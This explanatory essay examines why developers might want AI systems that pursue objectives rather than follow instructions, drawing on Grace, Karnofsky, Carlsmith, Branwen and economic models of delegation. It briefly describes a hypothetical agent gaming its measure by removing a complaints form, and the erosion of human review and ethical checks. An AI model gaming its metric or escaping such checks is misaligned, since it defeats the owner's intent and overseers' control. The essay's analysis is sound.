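# Why developers might want AI systems that pursue objectives rather than await instructions

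## What is the difference between giving an AI system an objective and giving it instructions?

A person can give an artificial intelligence system an objective or an instruction. An objective is the outcome she wants, and the system has to work out how to reach it. An instruction is a request for one particular piece of work, made after she has decided for herself how that work serves the outcome. A spreadsheet follows an instruction when it totals the column its user selects, as does a translation program when it translates the page it receives. More recently, companies have begun to sell systems that take a broad request, break it into steps and carry them out. The reasons for wanting such systems are partly economic. They also matter to the debate about AI safety, because a well-known argument that advanced AI could endanger humanity assumes that it will pursue objectives.

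A shop owner with 500 surplus bicycles to sell by the end of March could use an AI system in two ways. She could give it instructions, in which case she chooses an online marketplace over a clearance weekend in the shop, sets the price, plans the launch for the first week of February, and then asks the system for advert copy and a spreadsheet to track the stock. Or she could give it an objective, such as "sell them by the end of March for as much as you can", and the system would decide the rest, including where to list the bicycles, what to charge, whether to hold some back for the first warm weekend, and when to stop trying to sell to the public and call a wholesaler. The same software could work either way, and might even write the same advert.

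*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) questions the argument that superhuman AI is likely to end in catastrophe ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the long-run effects of AI. The first step of the argument is that such systems will be goal-directed, and one reason given for this is that goal-directed behaviour has economic value. Grace asks where that value would come from, and she has a name for the part of the work that passes from the person to the system.

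Her answer starts with someone who has an objective and wants to apply a machine's cognitive labour to it. If the system is goal-directed, that person gives it the objective and the system makes it happen. A similar system that is not an agent might do almost the same thinking, but an agent of some kind, such as a person, has to look at the objective, decide what should be done to achieve it, and ask the system for that. Only that step differs between the two cases, so it must be what the goal-directed system adds. In her words, "Goal-directedness means automating this high-level strategizing."

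The owner's share of the work may be small in hours, since writing the copy, working out margins and comparing competitors' prices take longer than choosing a marketplace. But her share continues after the adverts go up. If 180 bicycles are still in the storeroom in the second week of March, someone has to notice and decide whether to cut the price, and in the first arrangement the system sits idle until she does. Grace's wording also allows the decider to be another machine. If the owner puts a planning program between herself and the copywriting program, the copywriting program still works from instructions, but the two programs together work from an objective.

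Grace had sketched the idea eight years earlier in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), her notes for an online reading group on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. There she described goal-directedness as the extent to which an AI acts on a set of preferences, as opposed to reacting to stimuli or following rules whatever the consequences. She treated it as a rough substitute for human oversight: "The more you direct a machine, the less it needs to direct itself." She called the exceptions autonomous tools, such as a program that continually reads scientific papers and produces engaging science books without aiming at any particular result. The shop's equivalent would be a script that relists every unsold bicycle each night for one per cent less. Nobody directs the script from day to day, and it does not direct itself, because its writer worked out the strategy in advance. Grace thought such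 tools plausible only for a limited range of tasks.

Researchers on cooperation between programs drew a similar distinction in the 1990s. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, called delegation closed when the client specifies the task completely and expects only execution, and open when the client specifies only a result. They pointed out that open delegation necessarily includes at least finding and applying a plan, and sometimes choosing between alternatives. They described intermediate levels and doubted that delegation to an autonomous agent is ever completely closed, since the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions.

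Whether a request is an objective or an instruction therefore depends on the outcome one has in mind. If the outcome is selling 500 bicycles, "Write an advert for a hybrid bicycle" is an instruction, because the owner has already decided that an advert is the way to sell them. But the request leaves the wording open, so a system that drafts several versions and keeps the most persuasive one is pursuing a small objective.

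### Displaying a plan and executing it

An older and better-known division separates tool AI from agent AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set it out in May 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. His model of a tool is Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. He then wrote out the tool and the agent as two procedures:

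| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given the existing data D | Calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given the existing data D |
| Step 2 | Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to, which other actions also score well | Execute A |

Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the first step from the second, they can choose what the second step will be. Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, ran as an agent in the studio, but its makers could as easily have had it display its top candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents to argue that tools would be much safer. The distinction can be used without accepting that conclusion, and it divides systems differently from Grace's.

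Suppose the shop owner has a tool of Karnofsky's kind. She enters the number of bicycles, the date and her goal of getting as much for them as possible. The system compares the options and displays a plan to list 350 on the marketplace at $240 from 10 February, keep 150 for a spring weekend in the shop, and offer whatever remains to a wholesaler on 20 March. Below it are two runner-up plans with their expected takings. The owner still has to post every listing herself, but she didn't have to work out how to sell the bicycles. On Grace's account, the valuable step has already moved to the machine, even though the machine has only displayed plans.

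Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), written on behalf of the Singularity Institute, quotes a short program that Holden Karnofsky wrote to explain what he meant. The program turns the user's input into a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a score. It then predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, keeping the action with the highest score. The last line reports that action to the user. Everything before that line takes an objective and searches for a way to reach it. Yudkowsky calls such a system a "planning Oracle" (an oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions), which is a better name here than "tool AI".

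The owner still does some of the strategising. Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed, so its plan suits conditions on the day the tool computed it. If a rival shop closes in March and puts a lot of cheap bicycles on the local market, she has to notice and run the tool again. An agent that goes back to step 1 each time it finishes step 2 would also notice the change for her.

The reverse case, execution without strategising, is very common. The owner could fix the channel, the prices and the dates, and leave the system to post 500 listings, answer buyers' questions and change the prices on the days she chose. The system would do all this without deciding anything about how to sell bicycles. Strictly speaking, it would not be an agent in Karnofsky's sense either, because it skips his first step. Yudkowsky gives examples of software that acts without asking anyone: a computer reallocates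 its memory, a car changes its fuel mix, and factory robots move their arms. A robot that repeats a weld exactly as an engineer programmed it is executing without planning.

### Who sets the objective, who plans, who acts

It helps, then, to ask separately who sets the objective, who makes the plan and who carries it out.

| Case | Sets the objective | Makes the plan | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
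| Calculator | Person | Person | Person, with the system doing the sums |
| Route planner | Person, by naming a destination | System | Person |
| Coding assistant | Person | Person, if it only completes lines; mostly the system, if it gets a bug to fix | System writes the code, and a person may accept or reject it |
| Self-driving taxi | Passenger | System | System |
| System told to run a business | Owner, in broad terms | System | System, with staff and suppliers |

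Karnofsky draws the line between the route planner and the taxi. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, uses the same pair: a mapping program can give better driving directions than any human, but it does not drive the car. Grace draws the line higher up the table, between the calculator and the route planner. The owner's first arrangement belongs with the calculator, even though writing adverts takes far more intelligence than long division, and her second belongs at the bottom with the business.

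The coding assistant has no fixed place in the table, for reasons that have little to do with its capability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far a system is meant to operate without its user's involvement, and argue that it is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. To show this, they keep the model, its software tools and the computer constant, and follow one request through several levels, each named after the user's role. The request is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

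When the user is an *operator*, she decides to read reports first and look for datasets afterwards, while the system suggests search terms, summarises what she opens and completes her code. The system may be able to draw up a plan, but it leaves that to her. When she is a *collaborator*, the system drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the tasks. When she is a *consultant*, the system plans and takes the initiative, and she comments, asks for changes or pauses it, but may be unable to take over the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, summarises the remaining two levels. An *approver* has to step in only when the system meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, and an *observer* watches a system that makes all the decisions.

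On this scale, planning passes from the user to the agent somewhere between operator and consultant. From there up, the levels differ mainly in how often a person has a say. Graded scales like this are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort companies' own AI agents by risk, traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. But a single scale tends not to separate planning from execution. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator and runs in the background, processing large volumes of sums without supervision. It is highly autonomous by their definition, even though it does no strategising.

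In the first column of the table, the answer is always a person. The economic case requires only machines that pursue the objectives people give them, not machines with aims of their own. Only the last row is less clear. Some of the systems Grace imagines try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, and they make strategic plans, think about comparative advantage and forecast business dynamics. An objective that broad contains many narrower ones, such as whether to stock bicycles at all, and a system that makes the plan ends up setting those too.

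A system can pursue an objective and still wait to be given the next one. Bostrom distinguishes a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, from a sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. Grace's reading-group notes record his view that the distinction is slight. A self-driving taxi behaves much like a genie, since it waits for a passenger to name a destination and then makes every driving decision until it arrives.

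### Degrees of goal-directedness

This section has so far treated systems as either making the plan or not, but goal-directedness is a matter of degree. A system is more goal-directed the more it chooses its actions because of the outcome they lead to.

The utility maximiser is the extreme case. It always takes the action that scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes, given its beliefs. That is, it picks the action *a* that maximises the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's score. Grace points out that no physical system can do this, because the computation is intractable. Yudkowsky, replying to Karnofsky, illustrates the difficulty with the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but it took about thirty years of work to show that some position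 needs at least 20 moves and to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Finding the minimum for every position was still out of reach when he wrote.

Every real system that pushes towards an outcome, people included, is therefore what Grace calls a pseudo-agent. She arranges pseudo-agents on a rough spectrum, from a thermostat, to a thermostat with a better algorithm, to one that also controls the windows. Much further along, a system takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, by renovating the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Grace is not sure that one dimension is enough, because a tendency to modify oneself into a more consistent agent may be quite different from having consistent preferences to begin with.

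Grace is most interested in systems that behave less like utility maximisers than people do. She calls such a system a weak pseudo-agent if it still makes some desired outcome much more likely. It does not search for new ways to bring the outcome about or rebuild itself to pursue the outcome more consistently. Her example is a house-tidying robot made from a huge number of reflexes such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough of these rules, the robot would tidy the house fairly reliably, but it would not find strange new ways to tidy and should not be expected to cope in a house unlike those its designers had in mind. Grace thinks such systems provide some of the benefit of automated strategising, though less than a maximiser would, and she suspects that the market will favour something in this middle range.

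In his Open Philanthropy report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith looks at what happens inside the system. He says a system engages in "agentic planning" if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries out those plans. It must model how its possible actions cause outcomes, and use that model to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly on some set of criteria. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system has to fit this description closely enough that one can predict its behaviour by assuming the description is true. It doesn't need long-term aims or an explicit formula for its objective, and it doesn't have to maximise expected utility or plan in all circumstances.

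MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves, passes this test. Various self-driving cars also pass, as far as Carlsmith understood them, although they plan with poor and narrow models, something like a road map for long-range planning and predictions of behaviour on the road for short-range planning. Selling 500 bicycles for as much as possible would require a model that covers buyers, rival shops and the weather. Thermostats fail the test, so the bottom of Grace's spectrum lies outside Carlsmith's category.

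Carlsmith also complicates the example of Grace's robot by noting that all complex cognition consists of many simpler steps, so the fact that a behaviour is made of if-thens does not settle whether it resembles planning. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) offers a practical check, which is to see how a system behaves when conditions change. Two programs might play noughts and crosses identically, although one reads the rules and searches ahead for the best move (the minimax algorithm) and the other looks up its move in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses even to weak players.

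The same check works in the shop. Two programs might both be about to cut the price by a tenth on 1 March, with half the bicycles unsold. One is following a rule to make that cut if half the stock is left on that date. The other has estimated from sales so far that 200 bicycles would be left on the 31st at the current price. Then the city announces a subsidy for people who cycle to work, and enquiries double overnight. The first program still cuts the price, while the second revises its estimate and leaves the price alone, as the owner would have done if she were managing the plan herself.

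Carlsmith's definition also limits Grace's sentence, because it excludes systems that merely generate plans. A language model that receives the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:" and continues them with an excellent plan does not count, unless it selected that output to promote some objective. Carlsmith accepts that a system that can only answer questions may be an agent, if it chooses its answers for the sake of what they would bring about. But a shop owner who gets a sound plan from a language model has had much of her strategising done for her, possibly by something that isn't goal-directed in Carlsmith's sense. Grace's equation is therefore safer in one direction than in the other. A system must strategise to pursue an objective competently, but a person can get a good deal of strategising from a system that pursues no objective, provided she is willing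 to ask again whenever things change.

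## What is gained when the system, and not a person, decides the plan?

When a person decides the plan, she has to be available for every decision, and the system waits until she makes it. If the system decides instead, she saves time and the work continues without her. The system can also revise the plan as soon as the facts change, and it may find a plan she would never have thought of. These gains have different causes, and some depend more than others on a machine making the plan, though arguments for goal-directed AI often treat them as one.

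### Human attention

According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, people want to reach their destination without having to drive, rather than to get good driving directions. The essay also describes how the US Air Force came to rely so heavily on drones that it struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee them.

A system that decides the plan can let one person run many more projects. A manager who works 40 hours a week can run 20 projects if each needs two hours of planning a week. If a system takes over the planning and she spends only fifteen minutes a week on each project, saying what she wants and looking at the results, she can run 160. The gain depends largely on how long those remaining tasks take. If the results are hard to judge and she needs an hour and a half for each project, she can run only 26.

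Hadfield and Koh note in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production. Developers now want systems that can plan for themselves. In the paper's example, a system has to work out how to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a model to compare an AI that can work alone with one that can only advise. The model builds on the economist Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies, which explains why firms keep routine work away from their experts. Everyone in the model has one unit of time and a knowledge level *z* between 0 and 1. Each piece of work comes with a problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1, and the person who takes it on produces one unit of output if their knowledge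 exceeds the difficulty. Someone with *z* = 0.4 can therefore solve 40% of the problems they meet.

She can take the other 60% to a more knowledgeable colleague, a "solver", who spends an amount of time *h* on each request whether or not the solver knows the answer. A solver has time for *n* workers, where *n* × *h* × (1 − *z*) = 1. If each request takes half a unit of the solver's time and the workers have *z* = 0.4, the solver can support about 3.3 of them.

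Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, which all have the same knowledge and each need one unit of computing power. An autonomous AI can do whatever a person with its knowledge could do, so firms can use it as a worker or as a solver. A non-autonomous AI can only advise human workers. They prove that total output is strictly higher when AI is autonomous. The model contains more computing power than people could use for advice, so some of it goes unused if AI can only advise. If AI can also work alone, the leftover agents add to output. For example, if the agents' knowledge is 0.4, each leftover agent produces 0.4 units on average.

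Autonomous and non-autonomous AI also benefit different people. Suppose someone who can solve every problem rents autonomous AI workers with knowledge of 0.4. She can support 3.3 of them, and together they produce 3.3 units. Renting them costs her 1.3 units, since each could have produced 0.4 without her, so she keeps 2. On her own she would have produced 1. The least knowledgeable people do better with non-autonomous AI, which helps them with hard problems and doesn't compete with them for routine work. In the model, they also get it free because the idle computing power has no other use. Autonomous AI makes them worse off than having no AI unless its knowledge passes a certain threshold, above which they are better off.

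Ide and Talamàs prove that output rises when firms no longer need a person in every piece of work, but not that it rises when an AI chooses the plan. In their model, an "autonomous" AI does production work without a human worker. An AI that answers customers' complaints all day counts as autonomous even if a manager wrote the procedure. Ide and Talamàs don't specify where production opportunities come from, so nobody in their economy decides what is worth doing.

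Even that depends on some generous assumptions. One is that computing power is abundant compared with human time. Another is that there is always more work worth doing than people and machines can take on, since otherwise the extra agents would have nothing to produce. A third is that an AI worker that fails wastes only its own time and never ships a bad product that someone else has to fix. Ide and Talamàs acknowledge that real systems mostly fall between the two extremes.

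Rohin Shah, who proposed the noughts-and-crosses test, has a simpler argument from efficiency. People pursue goals, so they will want to build machines that help them reach those goals. He points out that this requires only the person and the machine together to be directed at the goal. The machine alone need not be, even if the person only decides each day's task. But if the machine is much more intelligent than the person, Shah thinks it is probably best to let it make most or all of the decisions, and the machine would then look mostly goal-directed by itself.

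### Speed

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much extra processors speed up a machine, also applies to a project that people and machines share. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. However large *s* gets, the overall speedup never exceeds 1 / (1 − *p*).

Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, 30 of them spent planning, and a machine can do any part of it twenty times faster.

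| Who does what | Days planning | Days on the rest | Days checking | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Person plans, machine does the rest | 30 | 3.5 | 0 | 33.5 | 3.0 |
| Person plans, machine does the rest instantly | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Machine does everything | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Machine does everything, person checks it | 1.5 | 3.5 | 10 | 15 | 6.7 |

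Planning took 30% of the time when people did everything, but it takes 90% once the machine does the rest, so speeding up execution further saves almost no time. Branwen therefore expects the gain from replacing the person to grow as AI improves, perhaps until it is worth replacing her with a system that is worse in many other respects. In the table, a machine that plans badly could discard five complete attempts and finish on the sixth after 30 days, still sooner than the person who planned carefully. This assumes that somebody can quickly tell when an attempt has failed, and that failure does no harm beyond the lost time.

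Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, in which firms buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the software can never make decisions more than twice as fast. Firms that want to stay profitable therefore keep few people in the loop, which leaves few people to work out what has gone wrong when an algorithm starts losing money.

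The relevant share is the person's share of elapsed time, which can be much larger than her share of the work. A decision that takes her ten minutes may hold a project up all night if the question arrives after she has gone home. Other delays have nothing to do with her. If 20 of the 70 days are spent waiting for a supplier that no machine can hurry, the project takes 52.5 days with a human planner and 24 with an automated one. Handing over the plan then makes the project about twice as fast, compared with nearly seven times as fast in the original example.

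### The bottleneck in software

Software is a good place to look for such a bottleneck, because AI tools now write a lot of the code and the steps around it leave records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and by the end of the study it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

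It reached the target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably accounts for only part of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, controlling for whatever affected everyone in the same month, and their main estimate was that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero.

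A 1.46-fold rise is large for a field study of coding tools, but small for a company where AI contributed to nearly every pull request. Amdahl's law suggests a reason. If AI had cut the time for writing code to nothing, a 1.46-fold rise would mean that writing code had taken about a third of the time behind each pull request. The other two thirds would have gone to everything else, including deciding what to build, testing, meetings and reviewing other people's code. This is only a rough estimate, since the pull requests also got longer and developers work on several things at once.

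He and colleagues have good evidence that human review had become a bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company largely got around this by having people review less of the code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests. Most of the added code was merged, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although that is a crude measure of quality.

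Review seems just as easy to skip elsewhere. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone but their author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found more review, with humans reviewing about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when each contributor gets equal weight, so it may have more to do with who submits AI-written code than with the code itself. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agentic tools.

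Merged code still needs work before it becomes a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan reported on in 2026, found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Slow human planning could explain the gap, but so could slow review or testing. The gap might also arise without any special bottleneck. If coding accounted for 36% of the time behind a release and became 2.8 times faster, releases would rise by 30% even if nothing else changed.

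Lack of demand is another possible explanation, though an incomplete one, because developers can release programs that nobody wants, even if they may not bother when they expect few users. Downloads would also be flat if developers had plenty of potential users but built the wrong things, and choosing the right thing to build is the kind of strategising that Grace has in mind.

These studies don't show how much human planning slows software development, because neither group measured how long people spent deciding what to build. There is good evidence that when code becomes faster to write, the delay moves to other stages. At the company that He and colleagues studied, some of it moved to review, and better plans from a machine would not have helped a reviewer with twice as much to read. To isolate the effect of planning, researchers would have to let a system choose what some teams build,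 let people choose for other teams, and compare how much customers use the results.

### Adjusting as facts arrive

A plan made in advance can only be based on what the planner knows at the time. Statisticians have worked out how much revising a plan can help by comparing experiments in which every test is fixed beforehand with adaptive experiments, in which each result helps decide the next test.

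Suppose an engineer wants to know, to the nearest kilogram, the load at which a type of cable snaps. She knows it is between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and each test uses up a cable. If she has to choose all the loads in advance, she needs about 1,000 cables, one for every kilogram. If she can choose each load after seeing the last result, she starts at 500. If the cable holds, she tries 750, and if it snaps, she tries 250. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten cables are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, let ε be the error she will accept, as a fraction of the range. The fixed plan needs a number of tests proportional to 1/ε, while the adaptive plan needs a number proportional to log(1/ε).

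Branwen gives this pair of rates as a known result for a toy problem, and more realistic gains are smaller. An experimenter who compares several options, and shifts her tests towards those that prove hard to measure, can do 50% better or more than one who tests them all equally. Queueing theory suggests that a small amount of choice provides most of the benefit. If each customer looks at two queues and joins the shorter one, the longest expected wait is far shorter than if customers join queues at random, but looking at three or more adds little.

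Adjusting the plan has its own risks. If the cables vary in strength and the one tested at 500 kilograms happens to be faulty, the engineer will search the wrong half of the range and never return to the other half. The fixed plan wastes hundreds of cables, but one faulty cable wouldn't ruin the result. In a business, colleagues and suppliers also have to organize their work around the plan, and they can't do that if it changes every hour.

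The gain doesn't always require a machine to make the plan. If each test takes a day, the engineer can choose every load herself and lose nothing. If each takes a second, she is the bottleneck again, but she could still write the halving rule into a simple program, which would adapt to each result without deciding anything about how to run the experiment. A goal-directed system is worth using when something happens that nobody wrote a rule for. If the cable holds but the clamp slips, for example, someone or something has to notice that the test no longer measures the cable and work out what to do instead.

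Branwen concludes more broadly from cases like these that a system able to choose its actions will be more intelligent as well as more useful. He traces this through many levels of a neural network. A network can learn which parts of an input to focus on and how long to keep computing, and it can learn faster by also selecting its own training examples. If it has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, another cat will teach it far more than another dog. A robot arm that moves at random may never grip anything, so a dataset of its movements may contain no successes to learn from, whereas an arm that keeps trying variations on its best attempt so far will improve.

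This argument is persuasive about how to build capable systems, but weaker as a case for letting them plan on a user's behalf, because most of these choices happen inside the system. A translation program may learn which words to concentrate on and still only translate the page it gets. Carlsmith makes a similar point about more sophisticated systems, which might predict events better if they planned what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. A customer could buy those better predictions and still make the decisions herself.

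### Plans no person would have found

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised expert commentators, who at first took it for a mistake. Shah uses the move in his other argument from efficiency, that goal-directed behaviour can find ways of reaching a goal that people would not have thought of. He calls such behaviour one of the few methods known to take AI beyond human performance.

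Branwen describes two stages in AlphaGo's training. In the first, the program learned to predict the moves people had made in recorded games, which brought it to a professional level. In the second, it played against itself, with winning as the measure of success. It found positions and tactics that appeared nowhere in the human games, and this made it better than any human player. Training a program only to copy people would not teach it to prefer winning moves that people never make.

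Go suits this method unusually well. The rules are exact, the program can play as many practice games as its makers can pay for, and nobody disputes who won. A company can't launch a new product a million times to see what happens. If a system proposes a strange launch plan, the plan could be brilliant or based on a mistake in the system's model of the customers, and the managers may have no cheap way to find out which.

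AlphaGo also didn't need to carry out its own plan. During the match a DeepMind researcher placed its stones, and he didn't need to understand move 37 to play it. So a person can benefit from carrying out plans she would never have found, as long as the work moves slowly enough for her to keep up and she is willing to follow advice she can't check. Shah thinks the argument from move 37 is good, but given the dangers of goal-directed systems, he would look for alternatives. For example, developers might teach a system to reason as people do and then run it for longer than any person could think.

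### Can an agent always match a tool?

Branwen argues that the best agent always performs at least as well as the best tool, and calls the proof trivial. An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no actions except to communicate. It can therefore match the tool when other actions would not help, and outperform it by taking those actions when they would.

The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, so that it can stop, and that it runs long enough to benefit from its exploration. A system that will handle only fifty customers may need thirty of them to learn that it should just answer their questions, and a plain question-answering tool would have served all fifty better. Branwen also concedes that agents are harder to build, may need more data and can take far more computing power to train, although they eventually perform better.

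The proof is hard to fault as a claim about options, since adding more can't make the best one worse. But a system may still choose badly, and more options give it more ways to do so. A developer gets whatever system her data and budget produce, which may be far from the best possible agent. "Better" here also means better by the agent's own measure of success. Suppose a company wants fewer complaints and gives a system the number of complaints as its measure. A tool might suggest removing the complaints form from the website, and a manager would reject the suggestion. An agent with access to the website could remove the form itself, and by its own measure it would have done better than the tool.

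### Which tasks need planning at all?

Carlsmith considers three reasons to expect developers to build systems that plan and understand their strategic situation, and gives usefulness the most weight. He thinks AI would be useful for far less without such systems, because many things people care about, such as selling a profitable product or running a successful experiment, seem to require agentic planning. He expects planning to matter most in complicated and unfamiliar situations with little opportunity for trial and error.

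Carlsmith is wary of his own argument, though. People often reason that because humans use some ability to do a task, an AI that does the task will need that ability too, and his impression is that such claims have a poor track record. A task that seems to require planning may need only a very large number of good habits. When he wrote in 2021, it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars were a similar surprise because they used narrow models. It's also doubtful how much squirrels plan when they bury nuts for the winter.

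Even a firm that needs a strategist might not need a single system to fill that role. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with four separate programs. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that the first predicts will do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks for other systems. None of the four has the goal of making the company rich, but together they do the executive's planning.

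A person could take over one of these jobs, such as the legal and ethical check. Carlsmith thinks this might be a useful safeguard, but also finds it plausible that firms will feel pressure to automate that job too, because a slow human causes more of the delay as the other parts get faster. In the project that machines could finish in five days, the person's ten days of checking take up two thirds of the total time.

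## When does it pay to hand over the plan, and when only the work?

A person who spends ten days checking a plan that a machine made in a day and a half is giving up time to keep control. Whether the checking is worth the time depends on how badly the plan would have served her unchecked. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s, with employees in place of machines. They call the person whose objective is at stake the principal and whoever acts for her the agent. AI researchers use "agent" differently, so "delegate" is clearer.

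Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared employment with an ordinary sale. In a sale, the two sides agree in advance on what the seller will deliver. In employment, the worker lets the employer choose the work later, within a range of tasks the worker accepts. The owner of the bicycle shop could contract in January for exactly 300 adverts, or hire an assistant and decide in March whether she needs adverts, repairs or somebody on the till. Waiting helps if she doesn't yet know what the season will be like. An AI system that awaits instructions is a lot like Simon's employee, with an unusually wide range of acceptable tasks.

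### Authority on paper and in practice

Simon's employer makes the plan, but she can only do that well if she knows enough. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have limited control over their company's board, for example, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose. A principal can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, she will do better to approve his proposal than to risk picking a worse one herself.

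In their model, the principal's best project earns her a profit of *B*. She learns which project that is with probability *E*. The subordinate learns what the projects are worth with probability *e*. If he does, he recommends his own favourite, which earns her a fraction α of *B* on average. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected profit is *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*, before subtracting the cost of her own research.

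Suppose the best project is worth $10,000 to a manager and her subordinate's favourite is worth $8,000 to her. He investigates the projects half the time, and she is so busy that she learns which is best only one time in five. She expects $2,000 from the cases in which she is informed and $3,200 from the rest, or $5,200 in all. If she lets him decide and he works no harder, she expects $5,000. She loses $200 because she can no longer overrule him when they both know the answer. But he has more reason to investigate if nobody can overrule him, and if he now does so 60% of the time, she expects $5,600.

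In this theory, an owner gains from giving up her right to overrule a delegate only because he then works harder. An AI system doesn't need that encouragement, so this reason for giving up the right mostly disappears. The other half of the theory still applies, since a busy owner who can overrule a system may rarely know enough to do so. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes this point about management, where an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on every decision.

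The problem of motivation also remains for people who work beside the system. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm with both an employee and an AI. The AI finds the firm's best project with a fixed probability and no effort. The employee has to work to find one, and the more often the AI decides which project to pursue, the less reason he has to try. Athey and her co-authors call this falling asleep at the wheel.

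The effect can be large. Under the paper's simple cost of effort, an employee without an AI always finds a project. Suppose that project is worth 90% as much to the firm as the best one. If the firm gives the final say to an AI that succeeds half the time, the employee works half as hard, and the firm's expected profit falls from 90% of the maximum to about 73%. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time before the firm is better off with it. Other assumptions about effort would give other numbers, but an owner who makes a system the planner and keeps an employee as a backup shouldn't expect him to stay as alert as he was.

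### A model with a biased delegate

A small model compares the benefit of the delegate's knowledge with the harm from his different aims. As far as the owner knows, the right price for her bicycles is equally likely to be anywhere between $200 and $300. The model uses a scale on which $200 is zero and $300 is one. Her sales manager knows the right price but would like to charge *b* more, perhaps because he wants a reputation for selling expensive bicycles. Her loss is the squared difference between the price they charge and the right price, so missing by $20 is four times as bad as missing by $10.

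If she decides alone, her best guess is the middle of the range, $250. Her error is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. The average square of numbers spread evenly between 0 and a maximum is a third of the maximum squared, so her average loss is a third of 0.25, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

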